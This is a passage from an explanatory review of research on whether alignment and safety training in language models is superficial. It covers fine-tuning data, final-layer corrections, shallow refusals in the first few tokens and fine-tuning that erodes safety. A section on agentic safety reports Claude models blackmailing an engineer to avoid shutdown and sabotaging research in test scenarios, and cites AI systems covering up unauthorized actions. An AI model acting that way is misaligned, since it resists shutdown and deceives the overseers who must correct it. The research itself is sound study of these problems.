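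Training on chess games did not help Llama-2-7B follow instructions and made little difference to OLMo-7B. Almost all the outputs were chess games, whatever the request. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because chess games open in so few ways that the opening is very easy to learn. The failure shows that practice with the chat layout is not enough by itself to teach a model to follow instructions.

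### A model made of three rules

Lin and colleagues had found that an aligned model mostly picks the tokens its base model ranks first. As Hewitt and colleagues point out, that doesn't make the remaining changes simple. A weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, and working out which of the others to change, and how, could still be very hard. To see whether simple changes are enough, they wrote a tiny language model by hand and multiplied its probabilities by those of Llama-2-7B:

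$$p_{\text{new}}(w\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\,p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)}{Z(x)},\qquad p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)\propto e^{r(w,x)}$$

Here w is a possible next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The score r(w, x) is the sum of the scores that three rules give the token. The formula multiplies the token's weight by e to the power of r(w, x), so a score of 0 leaves the weight unchanged.

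1. End the answer eventually. The score of the token that ends the text rises by 0.06 with every token of the response. After 50 tokens it is 3, which multiplies the base probability by about 20.
2. Change 15 tokens by a fixed amount everywhere. The rule lowers the scores of symbols from the chat layout and of words such as "I" and "should", which the base model tended to use to refuse harmless requests. It slightly raises line breaks, exclamation marks, and the symbols for lists and headings.
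3. Avoid repetition. Every token that has already appeared in the response loses 1.5 points, which cuts its weight to about a fifth.

Suppose the model is about to write the first token of its answer to the moon-landing request. The base probabilities below are invented, but the scores are real.

| Next token | Base probability | Score | Multiplier | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
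| An opening angle bracket (copies the chat layout) | 0.5 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.04 |
| "I" (often begins a refusal) | 0.3 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| "People" (begins an answer) | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.95 |

The rules contain nothing about the moon or about this request. "People" wins because they suppress its two rivals.

The combined model won 24.4% of comparisons with instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B, about as many as the model trained on the best narrow task. Removing any one of the three rules lowered the win rate, to 10.4% without the rule for ending the answer, 14.3% without the repetition rule, and 16.3% without the fixed changes.

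This is strong evidence that the base model already connects requests with answers, because the rules don't depend on what the user asked. But a win rate of 24.4% is still far from parity. Hewitt and colleagues print three answers and consider only one, an explanation of kickball, really good. Another, to a request about the names of the states, described the country instead. The researchers also chose the rules and weights by hand, using a separate set of 56 requests, so the rules reflect what they knew about how a base model goes wrong.

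### Conversation and capability

All these win rates measure how good a conversational answer looks to a language model. The comparison model had 7 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples, so even a 50% win rate would only mean matching a fairly weak assistant. The base model won just 2.4% partly because the test presented questions in a chat format it had not been trained to use. The same base model did far better with URIAL.

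An and colleagues measured conversation and capability on the same models. Three students judged whether each answer was acceptable, and six benchmarks tested knowledge, common sense and reasoning. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with the Alpaca data.

| Model | Acceptable answers | Average of six benchmarks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 59.9 | 55.7 |
| Response-tuned | 97% | 54.1 | 43.6 |
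| Instruction-tuned | 99% | 56.2 | 51.0 |

Tuning raised a model's share of acceptable answers from almost none to almost all, while its benchmark scores fell. An and colleagues tried four base models, three datasets and both kinds of tuning, and all 24 tuned models had lower average scores than their base models. These results are consistent with the hypothesis's prediction that this kind of training adds no knowledge. The 12-point drop on GSM8K after response tuning fits less well with the claim that only style changes, though we can't tell from the scores whether the model lost some ability or became worse at showing it.

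### Instruction data in pretraining

The base models might have followed instructions so readily because their developers had put instruction data into pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues could not be sure that Meta hadn't done this with Llama-2, so they repeated the response-tuning, ranking and narrow-task experiments on the February 2024 version of OLMo-7B, whose developers had said publicly that they did not intentionally include instruction data. The results were similar, so deliberate instruction data is an unlikely explanation. Hewitt and colleagues report the rule experiment only for Llama-2-7B, so it lacks this control.

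OLMo-7B's pretraining data may still have included many questions followed by answers on ordinary web pages. An and colleagues suggest that base models learn how responses relate to requests partly from Stack Exchange threads. That would be consistent with the hypothesis that models learn such things from pretraining.

The control would not work with OLMo 2, the next generation of the same model. Its developers added mid-training, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any phase between pretraining and post-training. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), this stage included 17 billion tokens of instruction data, more than 20,000 times as much text as the LIMA dataset.

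Developers add instruction data to mid-training because it improves the base model. For *Olmo 3* (2025), instruction data and written-out reasoning made up about 14% of a 100-billion-token mid-training mix. In a test on an earlier version of the mix, including this data raised the base model's mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7 and also raised its scores on every other group of benchmarks. The developers left out the special markers of the chat format because a base model trained with them kept writing them in its answers. In one trial, training with the markers cut the GSM8K score from 49 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers.

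Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, isolated the effect in a model with 1.9 billion parameters. They continued two training runs from the same saved copy, and the only difference was that instruction data made up 7% of the final phase in one of them.

| Benchmark | Without instruction data | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 43.8 | 51.2 |
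| GSM8K | 12.8 | 28.9 |
| HumanEval, programming | 12.2 | 18.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 63.2 | 57.8 |

Both runs produced what developers would call a base model. Li and colleagues describe the gains as inflated benchmark scores, and practice with exam-style questions could explain much of the improvement. They also say that public reports rarely state whether pretraining included instruction data, so outsiders often can't tell whether the base model they are testing was trained on it.

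By 2026 several developers were openly reporting that they used fine-tuning-style data before post-training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 25-trillion-token pretraining run that included such data on general topics, science and code, along with reasoning data. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes blending instruction data into the later stages of pretraining, and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a large collection of it in mid-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that coding models may get hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and records of AI agents at work before post-training begins. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a training process that no longer separates mid-training data from post-training data.

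The timing of this data can matter as well as its content. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens. For some models, 20% of those tokens (200 billion) were reasoning data in question-and-answer form. All the models then received further training on reasoning. Those that had seen reasoning data early finished 19% ahead on difficult benchmarks, and the others did not catch up even with more fine-tuning. Part of the lead may come from the amount of reasoning data rather than its timing.

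Akter and colleagues' result supports the pretraining claim if "pretraining" means everything that happens before a developer releases a base model, but counts against it if the word means learning from ordinary text, because the advantage came from the kind of examples that developers used to save for fine-tuning. The few-examples claim is also easier to satisfy with a recent base model. A thousand examples may turn such a model into a good assistant partly because it has already trained on millions of others.

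## How much of alignment, and of safety training, is surface change

Prompts, fine-tuning on narrow tasks and hand-written rules can each make a base model behave somewhat like an assistant, but they don't show how much of an aligned model's advantage is a surface change. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure this by changing only a base model's final layer. This reproduced all of the aligned model's gains on their safety tests, but only half to two thirds of its gain in mathematics.

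### Retraining only the final layer

A language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The final layer uses the hidden state to give every possible next token a score, called a logit. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Write f(x) for the hidden state that the base model computes from the text x, and W for the weights of its final layer. The logits are then W f(x). Chen and colleagues froze the whole base model and added a trainable correction, ΔW, to the final weights:

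$$\text{corrected logits}=(W+\Delta W)\,f(x)$$

They gave the corrected model and the aligned model the same text and adjusted ΔW to bring their predictions together. With q for the aligned model's probabilities at position t and p for the corrected model's, training minimises

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_t)$$

Chen and colleagues preferred this form of distillation to ordinary fine-tuning because outside text might have taught the model something the aligned model didn't know.

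Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and a line can open with either "##", which starts a heading, or "To". Each token has two weights, and its logit is the first number times the first weight plus the second number times the second weight. All the values here are invented.

| Token and its weights | Logit when the hidden state is (2, 1) | Logit when the hidden state is (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
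| "##", weights (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| "To", weights (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| "To" after the correction, weights (0.5, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The correction raises the probability of "To" from 0.27 to 0.73 with the first hidden state, but changes nothing with the second. So the correction can respond to the context, but only using information the frozen layers have already put into the hidden state.

Chen and colleagues call the knowledge that the correction captures superficial and the knowledge it misses deep. It is debatable whether the final layer is the right place to draw this line, since the correction has as many weights as the layer. The correction also affects the frozen layers indirectly, because each token selected with it becomes part of the text they process next, so a different opening can change what they compute.

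### Full recovery on safety, partial recovery on mathematics

The base models were Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, and the aligned models were their chat versions. Chen and colleagues trained the corrections on about 3,100 questions from the same four datasets they used for testing. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests.

| Model | GSM8K, correct | TruthfulQA, informative and true | AdvBench, harmful replies | ToxiGen, toxicity score |
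|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 34% | 66% | 0.77 |
| 7B with URIAL | 4.9% | 41% | 7% | 0.00 |
| 7B fine-tuned on LIMA data | 5.8% | 42% | 84% | 0.86 |
| 7B corrected | 14.0% | 66% | 0% | 0.00 |
| 7B aligned | 23.0% | 68% | 0% | 0.00 |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 23% | 80% | 0.85 |
| 13B with URIAL | 17.7% | 50% | 5% | 0.00 |
| 13B fine-tuned on LIMA data | 11.4% | 51% | 82% | 0.91 |
| 13B corrected | 22.6% | 55% | 0% | 0.00 |
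| 13B aligned | 32.4% | 71% | 0% | 0.00 |

On GSM8K, the correction closed 53% of the gap between the base and aligned models at 7B and 62% at 13B. On TruthfulQA, it closed 94% at 7B and 67% at 13B. The share rose with model size on GSM8K but fell on TruthfulQA, so these results don't show whether alignment becomes more or less superficial in larger models.

Base models solve more of these mathematics problems when the prompt includes worked examples, so 3.7% is a low starting point for measuring the gap. The comparison that puts the correction ahead of URIAL and LIMA is also partly unfair, because only the correction was trained on questions from the same datasets.

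Fine-tuning on LIMA's data, which includes only 13 refusals, made both models more likely to comply with a harmful request. A model can become less safe if it learns to answer requests without learning well enough which ones to decline.

The perfect safety scores don't rule out excessive refusal, because a model that refused everything would also produce no harmful replies. The corrected models clearly didn't refuse everything, or they would have failed GSM8K and TruthfulQA, but none of the four tests measures how often a model refuses a harmless request that sounds dangerous.

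Chen and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from the aligned model along 100 test answers. Without the correction, the divergence was largest in roughly the first ten tokens. The correction brought it close to zero there but removed less of it later in the answer. This suggests that alignment changes the opening of an answer most, and that by their definition the change there is also the most superficial.

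### The bakery problem

In one GSM8K problem, Toula buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen mini cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen mini cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The correct total is $694.

- The base model wrote a heading, added the three prices and answered $203, ignoring how many dozen she bought.
- The corrected model opened with "To find the total cost" and correctly worked out $204, $160 and $330. It then added them up to $894.
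- The aligned model found the same three amounts and added them correctly.

Most of the tokens the correction changed look stylistic. It replaced "##" with "To" and "solve" with "find". But after this opening, the frozen layers multiplied each price by its quantity, which the base model had not done in its own answer. The step-by-step layout led to the right plan, much as nudging had in the basketball problem.

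The base model still got the addition wrong when it had the aligned model's layout to follow. Chen and colleagues gave it the aligned model's answer up to each token, and at one point it gave an 8 a higher probability than the 6 the aligned model wrote. They conclude that alignment improved the model's ability to reason and to integrate context, which a change to the final layer can't provide.

One wrong digit is weak evidence for that conclusion. The base model might add the same three numbers correctly in some attempts, in which case alignment made it more reliable at something it could already do. The correction may also have missed things that a final layer could have learned from more than 3,100 questions. The experiment is good evidence that some of alignment goes beyond a simple reweighting of tokens, but it doesn't show whether that part is new ability.

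### Moving the correction to another model

A correction to one model's final layer won't work on another model, because their hidden states differ. Llama-2 models of every size share a vocabulary, however, so Chen and colleagues trained a second version that takes the base model's highest logits as input instead. They trained it only on the 7B pair and then attached it to the 13B base model.

The 13B model's GSM8K score rose from 6.6% to 16.8%, a larger gain than the same version gave the 7B model (3.7% to 11.1%). The 13B model's TruthfulQA score rose from 23% to 55%, and its harmful replies fell to zero. Both models received the same correction, so, as with proxy-tuning, the larger model's higher scores must come from its own pretraining.

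They also used this version to repair Llama-2-7B-chat after further fine-tuning had raised its rate of harmful replies from 0% to 96%. The model's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, had stayed at about 46.5% during that fine-tuning. Attaching the stored correction reduced the rate of harmful replies to 8% and lowered the MMLU score by one point. The URIAL prompt, which had worked well on the base model, reduced the rate only to 93%.

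This model lost nearly all of its refusals but no measurable knowledge, and a simple add-on restored most of the refusals. Whether this makes safety training superficial depends on what the word means. A behaviour may take little training to instil, be easy to remove, or appear only in a narrow range of contexts, and any of these can be true without the others. The hypothesis directly predicts only the first, through its claim about small training sets. It makes no prediction about how long a behaviour survives later training.

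### Refusals in the first few tokens

The best-known evidence that safety training is shallow comes from the chat models of 2023 and early 2024. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the replies. Llama-2-7B-chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's chat version began 96.7% with "I am unable".

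They then started the base models' replies with a refusal phrase and let them continue.

| Base model | Harmful replies, no set opening | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

Starting a base model's response with a few words of refusal, such as "I apologize, but I cannot", made it nearly as safe as an aligned model. The pretraining data contained many refusals, and people who write those words seldom go on to do what they declined. This is the clearest case of alignment selecting a kind of text that the model could already write. The base models did not start refusals on their own, however, so the researchers started one for every request.

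Qi and colleagues compared the next-token predictions of base and aligned models over the course of harmful answers and found that the KL divergence between them was much larger in the first few tokens than later. Training had changed how a reply opens but had changed little of what follows if the opening is not a refusal. They argue that this is a common cause of several known weaknesses in aligned models.

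Their explanation is that training rarely requires a model to learn more. In supervised fine-tuning, people don't naturally write examples that begin to comply with a harmful request and then stop. In RLHF, the reward depends on the model's own replies. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes how it would continue one.

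If this explanation is right, different training should produce deeper changes. When Qi and colleagues added examples in which a reply starts badly and then turns back to a refusal, the model differed from its base version further into the answer and was often more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a larger effect from training on preferences in stages than from standard direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. Averaged over three models, its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 was 9.0 for staged training and 3.3 for the standard method. Shallowness therefore seems to result from particular training data and methods rather than from safety training itself.

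A model can also recognise more than its outputs show. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) used probes to look for signs that a model recognises its own answer as harmful. The signal grew stronger as a harmful answer went on, but it was hard to read at the answer's ordinary words and appeared clearly only when the researchers inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. The model recognised the harm but didn't act on it, which is the same gap between stored and usable knowledge that researchers have found with facts.

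### The superficial safety alignment hypothesis

Li and Kim (2024) made a narrower claim based on these ideas in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*. They proposed that when a model can carry out a harmful request, safety training teaches it to choose between fulfilling the request and refusing. In effect, the model learns to sort requests into these two classes and learns a standard way to refuse.

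They predicted that a task this simple would depend on only a small part of the network. About 1.3–1.4% of the units in the models they tested were critical to safety in this sense, and freezing them during later fine-tuning limited how much safety the models lost. They also found that aligned models lean towards refusal in their early layers, so the change isn't confined to the output.

Deciding whether to refuse or comply can be hard even though there are only two options, just as it can be hard for a jury to decide between guilty and not guilty. LIMA's mixed record on refusals suggests that the claim that a few examples are enough holds up well for the wording of a refusal and much less well for recognising when to refuse.

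Li and Kim see a similar weakness in existing training. In *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (2025), they argue that developers assume a model will learn to judge safety by itself while it learns to refuse, and that this assumption is a basic cause of superficial results. They propose making that judgement an explicit part of training.

### How later fine-tuning wears safety away

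Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model for a particular job on harmless data. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that this commonly and quickly weakens the model's refusals, though how much depends heavily on the task.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that aligned models that had almost never complied with harmful requests could do so up to 85.7% of the time after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. In a parallel test, a model they had trained on science questions lost only about 10% of its accuracy after the same amount of harmless fine-tuning.

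Guo and colleagues compared the examples that conflicted most with the safety training, those that conflicted least, and a random selection. All three weakened safety to a similar degree, which suggests that the damage did not come from just a few conflicting examples.

To see what had changed inside the model, they applied the final layer to the hidden states of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. This shows which token the model is leaning towards part of the way through its computation. At each layer they calculated a margin:

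$$\text{margin}=\text{highest logit of a refusal token}-\text{highest logit of a compliance token}$$

Before the extra fine-tuning, the refusal logits exceeded the compliance logits near the output, so the model refused. Afterwards, the refusal logits still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance logits rose earlier and went higher. The model still had its refusal signal, but a stronger compliance signal outweighed it.

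Copying hidden states between the two versions of the model suggested that the final layer had the greatest influence on which signal prevailed. By Guo and colleagues' measure, refusals had become 11.2 times as sensitive to small changes in the weights in one part of that layer, compared with 1.2 times for answers to science questions. This doesn't necessarily contradict Li and Kim's finding about early layers, because a model could detect a harmful request in its early layers and determine its response in later ones.

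The damage was also easy to repair. Training on a small number of safety examples restored the refusals, and starting each reply with a fixed refusal phrase halved the rate of harmful replies without any training. These small fixes probably wouldn't have worked if the fine-tuning had erased the model's ability to recognize harmful requests.

All this fits the pretraining claim, but fragility alone is weak evidence that a behaviour is superficial. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that bad behaviour is fragile too. When they fine-tuned base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to be safer and then trained them on unsafe data, the models quickly returned to their original behaviour. Models trained first to misbehave and then on harmless data stopped misbehaving within a few training steps. Longer initial training didn't prevent either reversal.

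Their theory is that part of every fine-tuning update pushes against the model's current behaviour, because training on new text takes probability away from whatever the model now tends to write. In a simplified version, this rebound at one position in the reply is

$$F=-\pi^{+}\sum_i (\tilde\pi^{+}_i)^2+\pi^{-}\sum_i (\tilde\pi^{-}_i)^2$$

Here π⁺ is the probability that the reply will turn out safe, and π⁻ is the probability that it won't. The terms with a tilde are the probabilities of each token i within the safe and unsafe replies. A negative F pushes the model towards unsafe replies.

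Suppose a model is safe 90% of the time, and its unsafe replies open with ten different words equally often. If every safe reply opens with the same word, F is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.89. If the safe replies also open with ten words equally often, F is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.08. Safety that relies on one stock phrase should therefore disappear much faster. The models that Qi and colleagues studied opened nearly all their refusals in the same few ways.

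Huang and colleagues tested this by training models on four sets of safe replies, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on more varied replies became safer and lost their safety more slowly. These results are consistent with the theory, but the experiments did not measure its forces directly and covered only supervised fine-tuning on fairly small datasets.

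Behaviour that is easily removed isn't always completely gone. Huang and colleagues reversed the training of several models, after which all of them scored about the same, and then trained them on the original data again. Models that had received more of the original training relearned the behaviour faster, and the same was true of misbehaviour. A test of behaviour alone would not have distinguished these models before relearning began.

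### Training that carries over to new situations

AI models now also work as agents that send emails and run programs, and a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may not behave safely as an agent. In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models, like those of other companies, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional scenarios, including one where the model had the option to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

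In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. They suggest that in an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. In one of the scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, so its safety training seems to have been tied partly to the character it was playing.

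Researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often the model misbehaved, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI acts well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
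| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first two training sets showed the AI taking the same kind of action in nearly the same situations as the test, but the more effective set also explained why the AI acted that way. The explanations affected whether the model blackmailed anyone, which is more than a change of style, even if a written explanation could be called a format.

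The advice data is the most interesting case because it is so unlike the test. The user has the dilemma, and the model only discusses it, without using any tools. Yet training on this data matched the effect of a set 28 times as large and produced the best overall result on a broader automated audit of the model's behaviour. Training on scenarios close to the test improved the test score without improving the audit result as much. A small amount of advice data therefore changed behaviour well beyond the advice setting. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, misbehaviour was 19%.

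Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about those principles and on stories about AIs that behave well, before a general round of chat training. The largest set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Models learned the principles better from documents than from the same content rewritten as chats. They think that a model learns facts about the world mainly from documents and learns how to use them from chats. This is close to the hypothesis's claim about pretraining, except that the documents came after the main pretraining run and changed the model's behavior as well as its knowledge.

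The improvements lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning, but that stage was also meant to make the model less harmful. Lasting through it is a much easier test than lasting through the unrelated fine-tuning that Guo and colleagues used, so the results provide little evidence about how easily such behaviour could be removed.

A second study found that fairly brief training could produce fixes that generalised. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each attempt used about half an hour of training on one processor. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

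Others at Anthropic are less optimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He wrote this in December 2026, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results. He also notes that Claude and other AI systems have since directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

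The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues had to search for data that generalised, and their first attempts mostly failed. They also warn that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that they don't fully understand why the successful methods work. Their experiments are good evidence that alignment training can change more than the surface, while Lindsey's assessment suggests that it often doesn't, even at a company trying hard to make deeper changes.

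## What more fine-tuning data adds on reasoning tasks

Most of the evidence for the claim that a few fine-tuning examples are enough comes from open-ended conversation. On reasoning problems, a model's score often keeps rising long after the first thousand fine-tuning examples.

Raghavendra and colleagues showed this with base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families. They fine-tuned each model on one task at a time, starting with 100 examples and adding more until the training set ran out or they reached 10,000.

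- Mathematics: GSM8K problems, with 7,500 for training.
- Multi-step questions: for example, what government post the star of the film *Kiss and Tell* later held. The model first has to work out that the star was Shirley Temple. There were 2,700 training questions.
- Code: 10,000 programming examples.
- Instruction following: either Conifer, whose requests come with many constraints, or Dolly, whose requests are plainer. The test was IFEval.

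### The scaling law

Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

$$P=a\,D^{1/b}$$

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Doubling D multiplies accuracy by 2^(1/b), so extra data helps little when b is large. For Llama-3 8B on mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. Each doubling therefore multiplies accuracy by about 1.095, so accuracy would rise from 48% with 1,000 examples to about 52.5% with 2,000. Doubling accuracy would take about 200 times as much data.

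The table gives the relative gain from doubling the data, worked out from the coefficients in the paper's appendix.

| Task | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9.5% | 15.0% | 13.5% |
| Multi-step questions | 9.3% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| Code | 3.0% | 4.0% | 10.2% |
| Instruction following (Conifer) | 6.0% | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| Instruction following (Dolly) | 3.3% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

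The mathematics results count against the claim that a few examples are enough. The fitted curve for Llama-3 8B rises from 48% at 1,000 examples to 62% at 7,500. On code, the same model gains only about four points between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, so a supporter of the hypothesis could fairly say the first 1,000 are enough.

The exact formula is less reliable than the upward trend. Each curve is fitted to only a handful of training sizes, and a second fit for Llama-3 8B in the same appendix gives b as 7.28. The law also can't hold beyond about 280,000 examples, where it predicts a perfect score. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, had earlier fitted a different rule to GSM8K, in which each doubling of the fine-tuning data adds a fixed number of points. *MathScale* (2024) reports nearly the same pattern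 for Llama-2 7B with up to two million examples.

The two scaling studies also disagree about whether better base models gain less from extra examples. They should if pretraining supplies the ability, and Yuan and colleagues found that they do. In the later study, however, the fitted curves show that doubling the data from 1,000 examples adds about 5.5 points for Llama-3 70B and 4.7 for Llama-3 8B. The larger model's relative gain is smaller because it starts from a much higher score.

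GSM8K's test problems may have leaked into pretraining data, so Raghavendra and colleagues retested their mathematics models on GSM1k, a private imitation of GSM8K, and saw a similar trend. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) report in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that human writers produced GSM1k's 1,205 problems without help from a language model. When other people tried to pick the one new problem out of a set of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than chance. The Llama-3 8B base model scored 50.2% on GSM8K and 44.8% on GSM1k, so leaked problems may well have inflated its GSM8K score, but they don't explain why its score keeps rising with more fine-tuning data.

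### Assistant examples against task examples

In the same study, GPT-4o preferred a copy of Llama-3 8B trained on LIMA's assistant data to a far more accurate copy trained on mathematics. GPT-4o used the judging prompt from the LIMA paper. The table adds the same comparison for multi-step questions, with each task copy trained on 1,000 examples of its task.

| | LIMA copy | Task copy |
|---|---|---|
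| GSM8K, correct | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| GSM8K, judge's preference | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions, correct | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-step questions, judge's preference | 20% | 57% |

The judge did badly on the mathematics problems, even allowing that a judge might reasonably prefer the friendlier of two wrong answers. The task copy was right and the LIMA copy wrong on at least 32% of the problems, but the judge almost never chose the task copy and called only 14% of the problems a draw. It must therefore have preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of the problems.

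This bound depends on the accuracy scores being right, but automatic scoring may have missed correct answers in the LIMA copy's chatty replies. The task copy had learned to put its answer after four hash signs, which the LIMA copy was not trained to do. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus scored 80.2% on GSM8K when software extracted its answers and 95.5% when people did.

We can't tell from a win rate whether alignment changed a model's mathematical ability. The same doubt applies to LIMA's win rates, although those came from human raters and mostly everyday requests. The judge's preferences did match the accuracy scores on the multi-step questions, so they are not always misleading. Raghavendra and colleagues recommend testing models on benchmarks with checkable answers as well as by preference.

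### Formatting errors and reasoning errors

To find out what models learned from the extra examples, Raghavendra and colleagues collected wrong answers from the base model and copies trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set. They used GPT-4o to label each wrong answer for three kinds of mistake, and an answer could have more than one.

- Formatting: the answer doesn't follow the pattern of the training data, which for GSM8K is an explanation, four hash signs and a final number.
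- Reasoning: a step misunderstands the problem or doesn't follow.
- Calculation: the arithmetic is wrong.

Formatting errors had largely disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning and calculation errors kept falling. The model learned the format quickly, which fits the hypothesis. But it still got many problems wrong after that, and got fewer wrong with more training, which counts against the view that the format is all there is to learn.

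The paper also argues that reasoning drives the improvement, because reasoning errors correlate more closely with total errors than formatting errors do. For Llama-3 8B on mathematics, r² (the share of variation in total errors that each count explains) is 0.98 for reasoning and 0.93 for formatting. Such a small difference is weak evidence for a causal claim, especially with only four versions of the model. Any two counts that fall as training data grows will correlate. Reasoning errors also track the total because a wrong answer to a word problem nearly always contains a bad step. The gap is wider on multi-step questions (0.99 against 0.83), but the same objections apply.

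A "reasoning error" label also doesn't show whether a model lacks a skill or has it but uses it unreliably. The paper leaves this open when it concludes that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively".

### Worked examples in the prompt as a test of elicitation

To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, the study tested every model without worked examples in the prompt. That is sensible for this purpose, but it makes the base model look weak. If a few worked examples bring the base model's accuracy up to the fine-tuned model's, the base model already had the skill.

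Zhang and colleagues published GSM8K scores for the same three base models using two different prompts. One contained five GSM8K problems with solutions, and the other contained eight simpler problems from elsewhere. The table shows these scores beside the fitted curves from the scaling study.

| Base model | With worked examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned on 1,000 | Fine-tuned on 7,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
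| Llama-3 8B | 50–55% | 48% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 39–43% | 33% | 49% |
| Llama-2 7B | 14% | 15% | 22% |

For these models, fine-tuning on a thousand problems helped no more than showing the base model five or eight of them in a prompt, and for Mistral it helped less. Training on all 7,500 beat the better prompt by about six to eight points. So most of what fine-tuning seemed to add was already available from the base model. The LIMA copy scored only 14.7%, but its base model could solve half of these problems, so the low score mainly reflects a failure to show that ability, or perhaps some damage to it.

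Worked examples also account for more of the gap in larger models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports its base models' scores with eight worked examples. The base and chat models' scores without examples come from Chen and colleagues' final-layer study and Liu and colleagues' proxy-tuning study.

| Llama-2 size | Base, no examples | Base, eight examples | Chat version, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.7% | 14.6% | 23.0% |
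| 13B | 6.6% | 28.7% | 32.4% |
| 70B | 9.6% | 56.8% | 51.8% |

The examples close a little over half of the gap between the base and chat models at 7B, and the base model overtakes the chat model at 70B. These shares are approximate because the prompts and scoring differed between studies. Still, a difference this large is unlikely to come from scoring alone.

A better fine-tuning recipe produces a much larger gain. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on the whole GSM8K training set and reached 41.6%, about twice the 22% on Raghavendra and colleagues' curve and nearly three times the score with worked examples. One possible reason for the gap is that Raghavendra and colleagues generated answers with a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse a number it has already written. Whatever the cause, the gap makes it hard to attribute a single effect to 7,500 examples.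 *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports similar variation, with the same base model scoring very differently after fine-tuning on different reasoning datasets.

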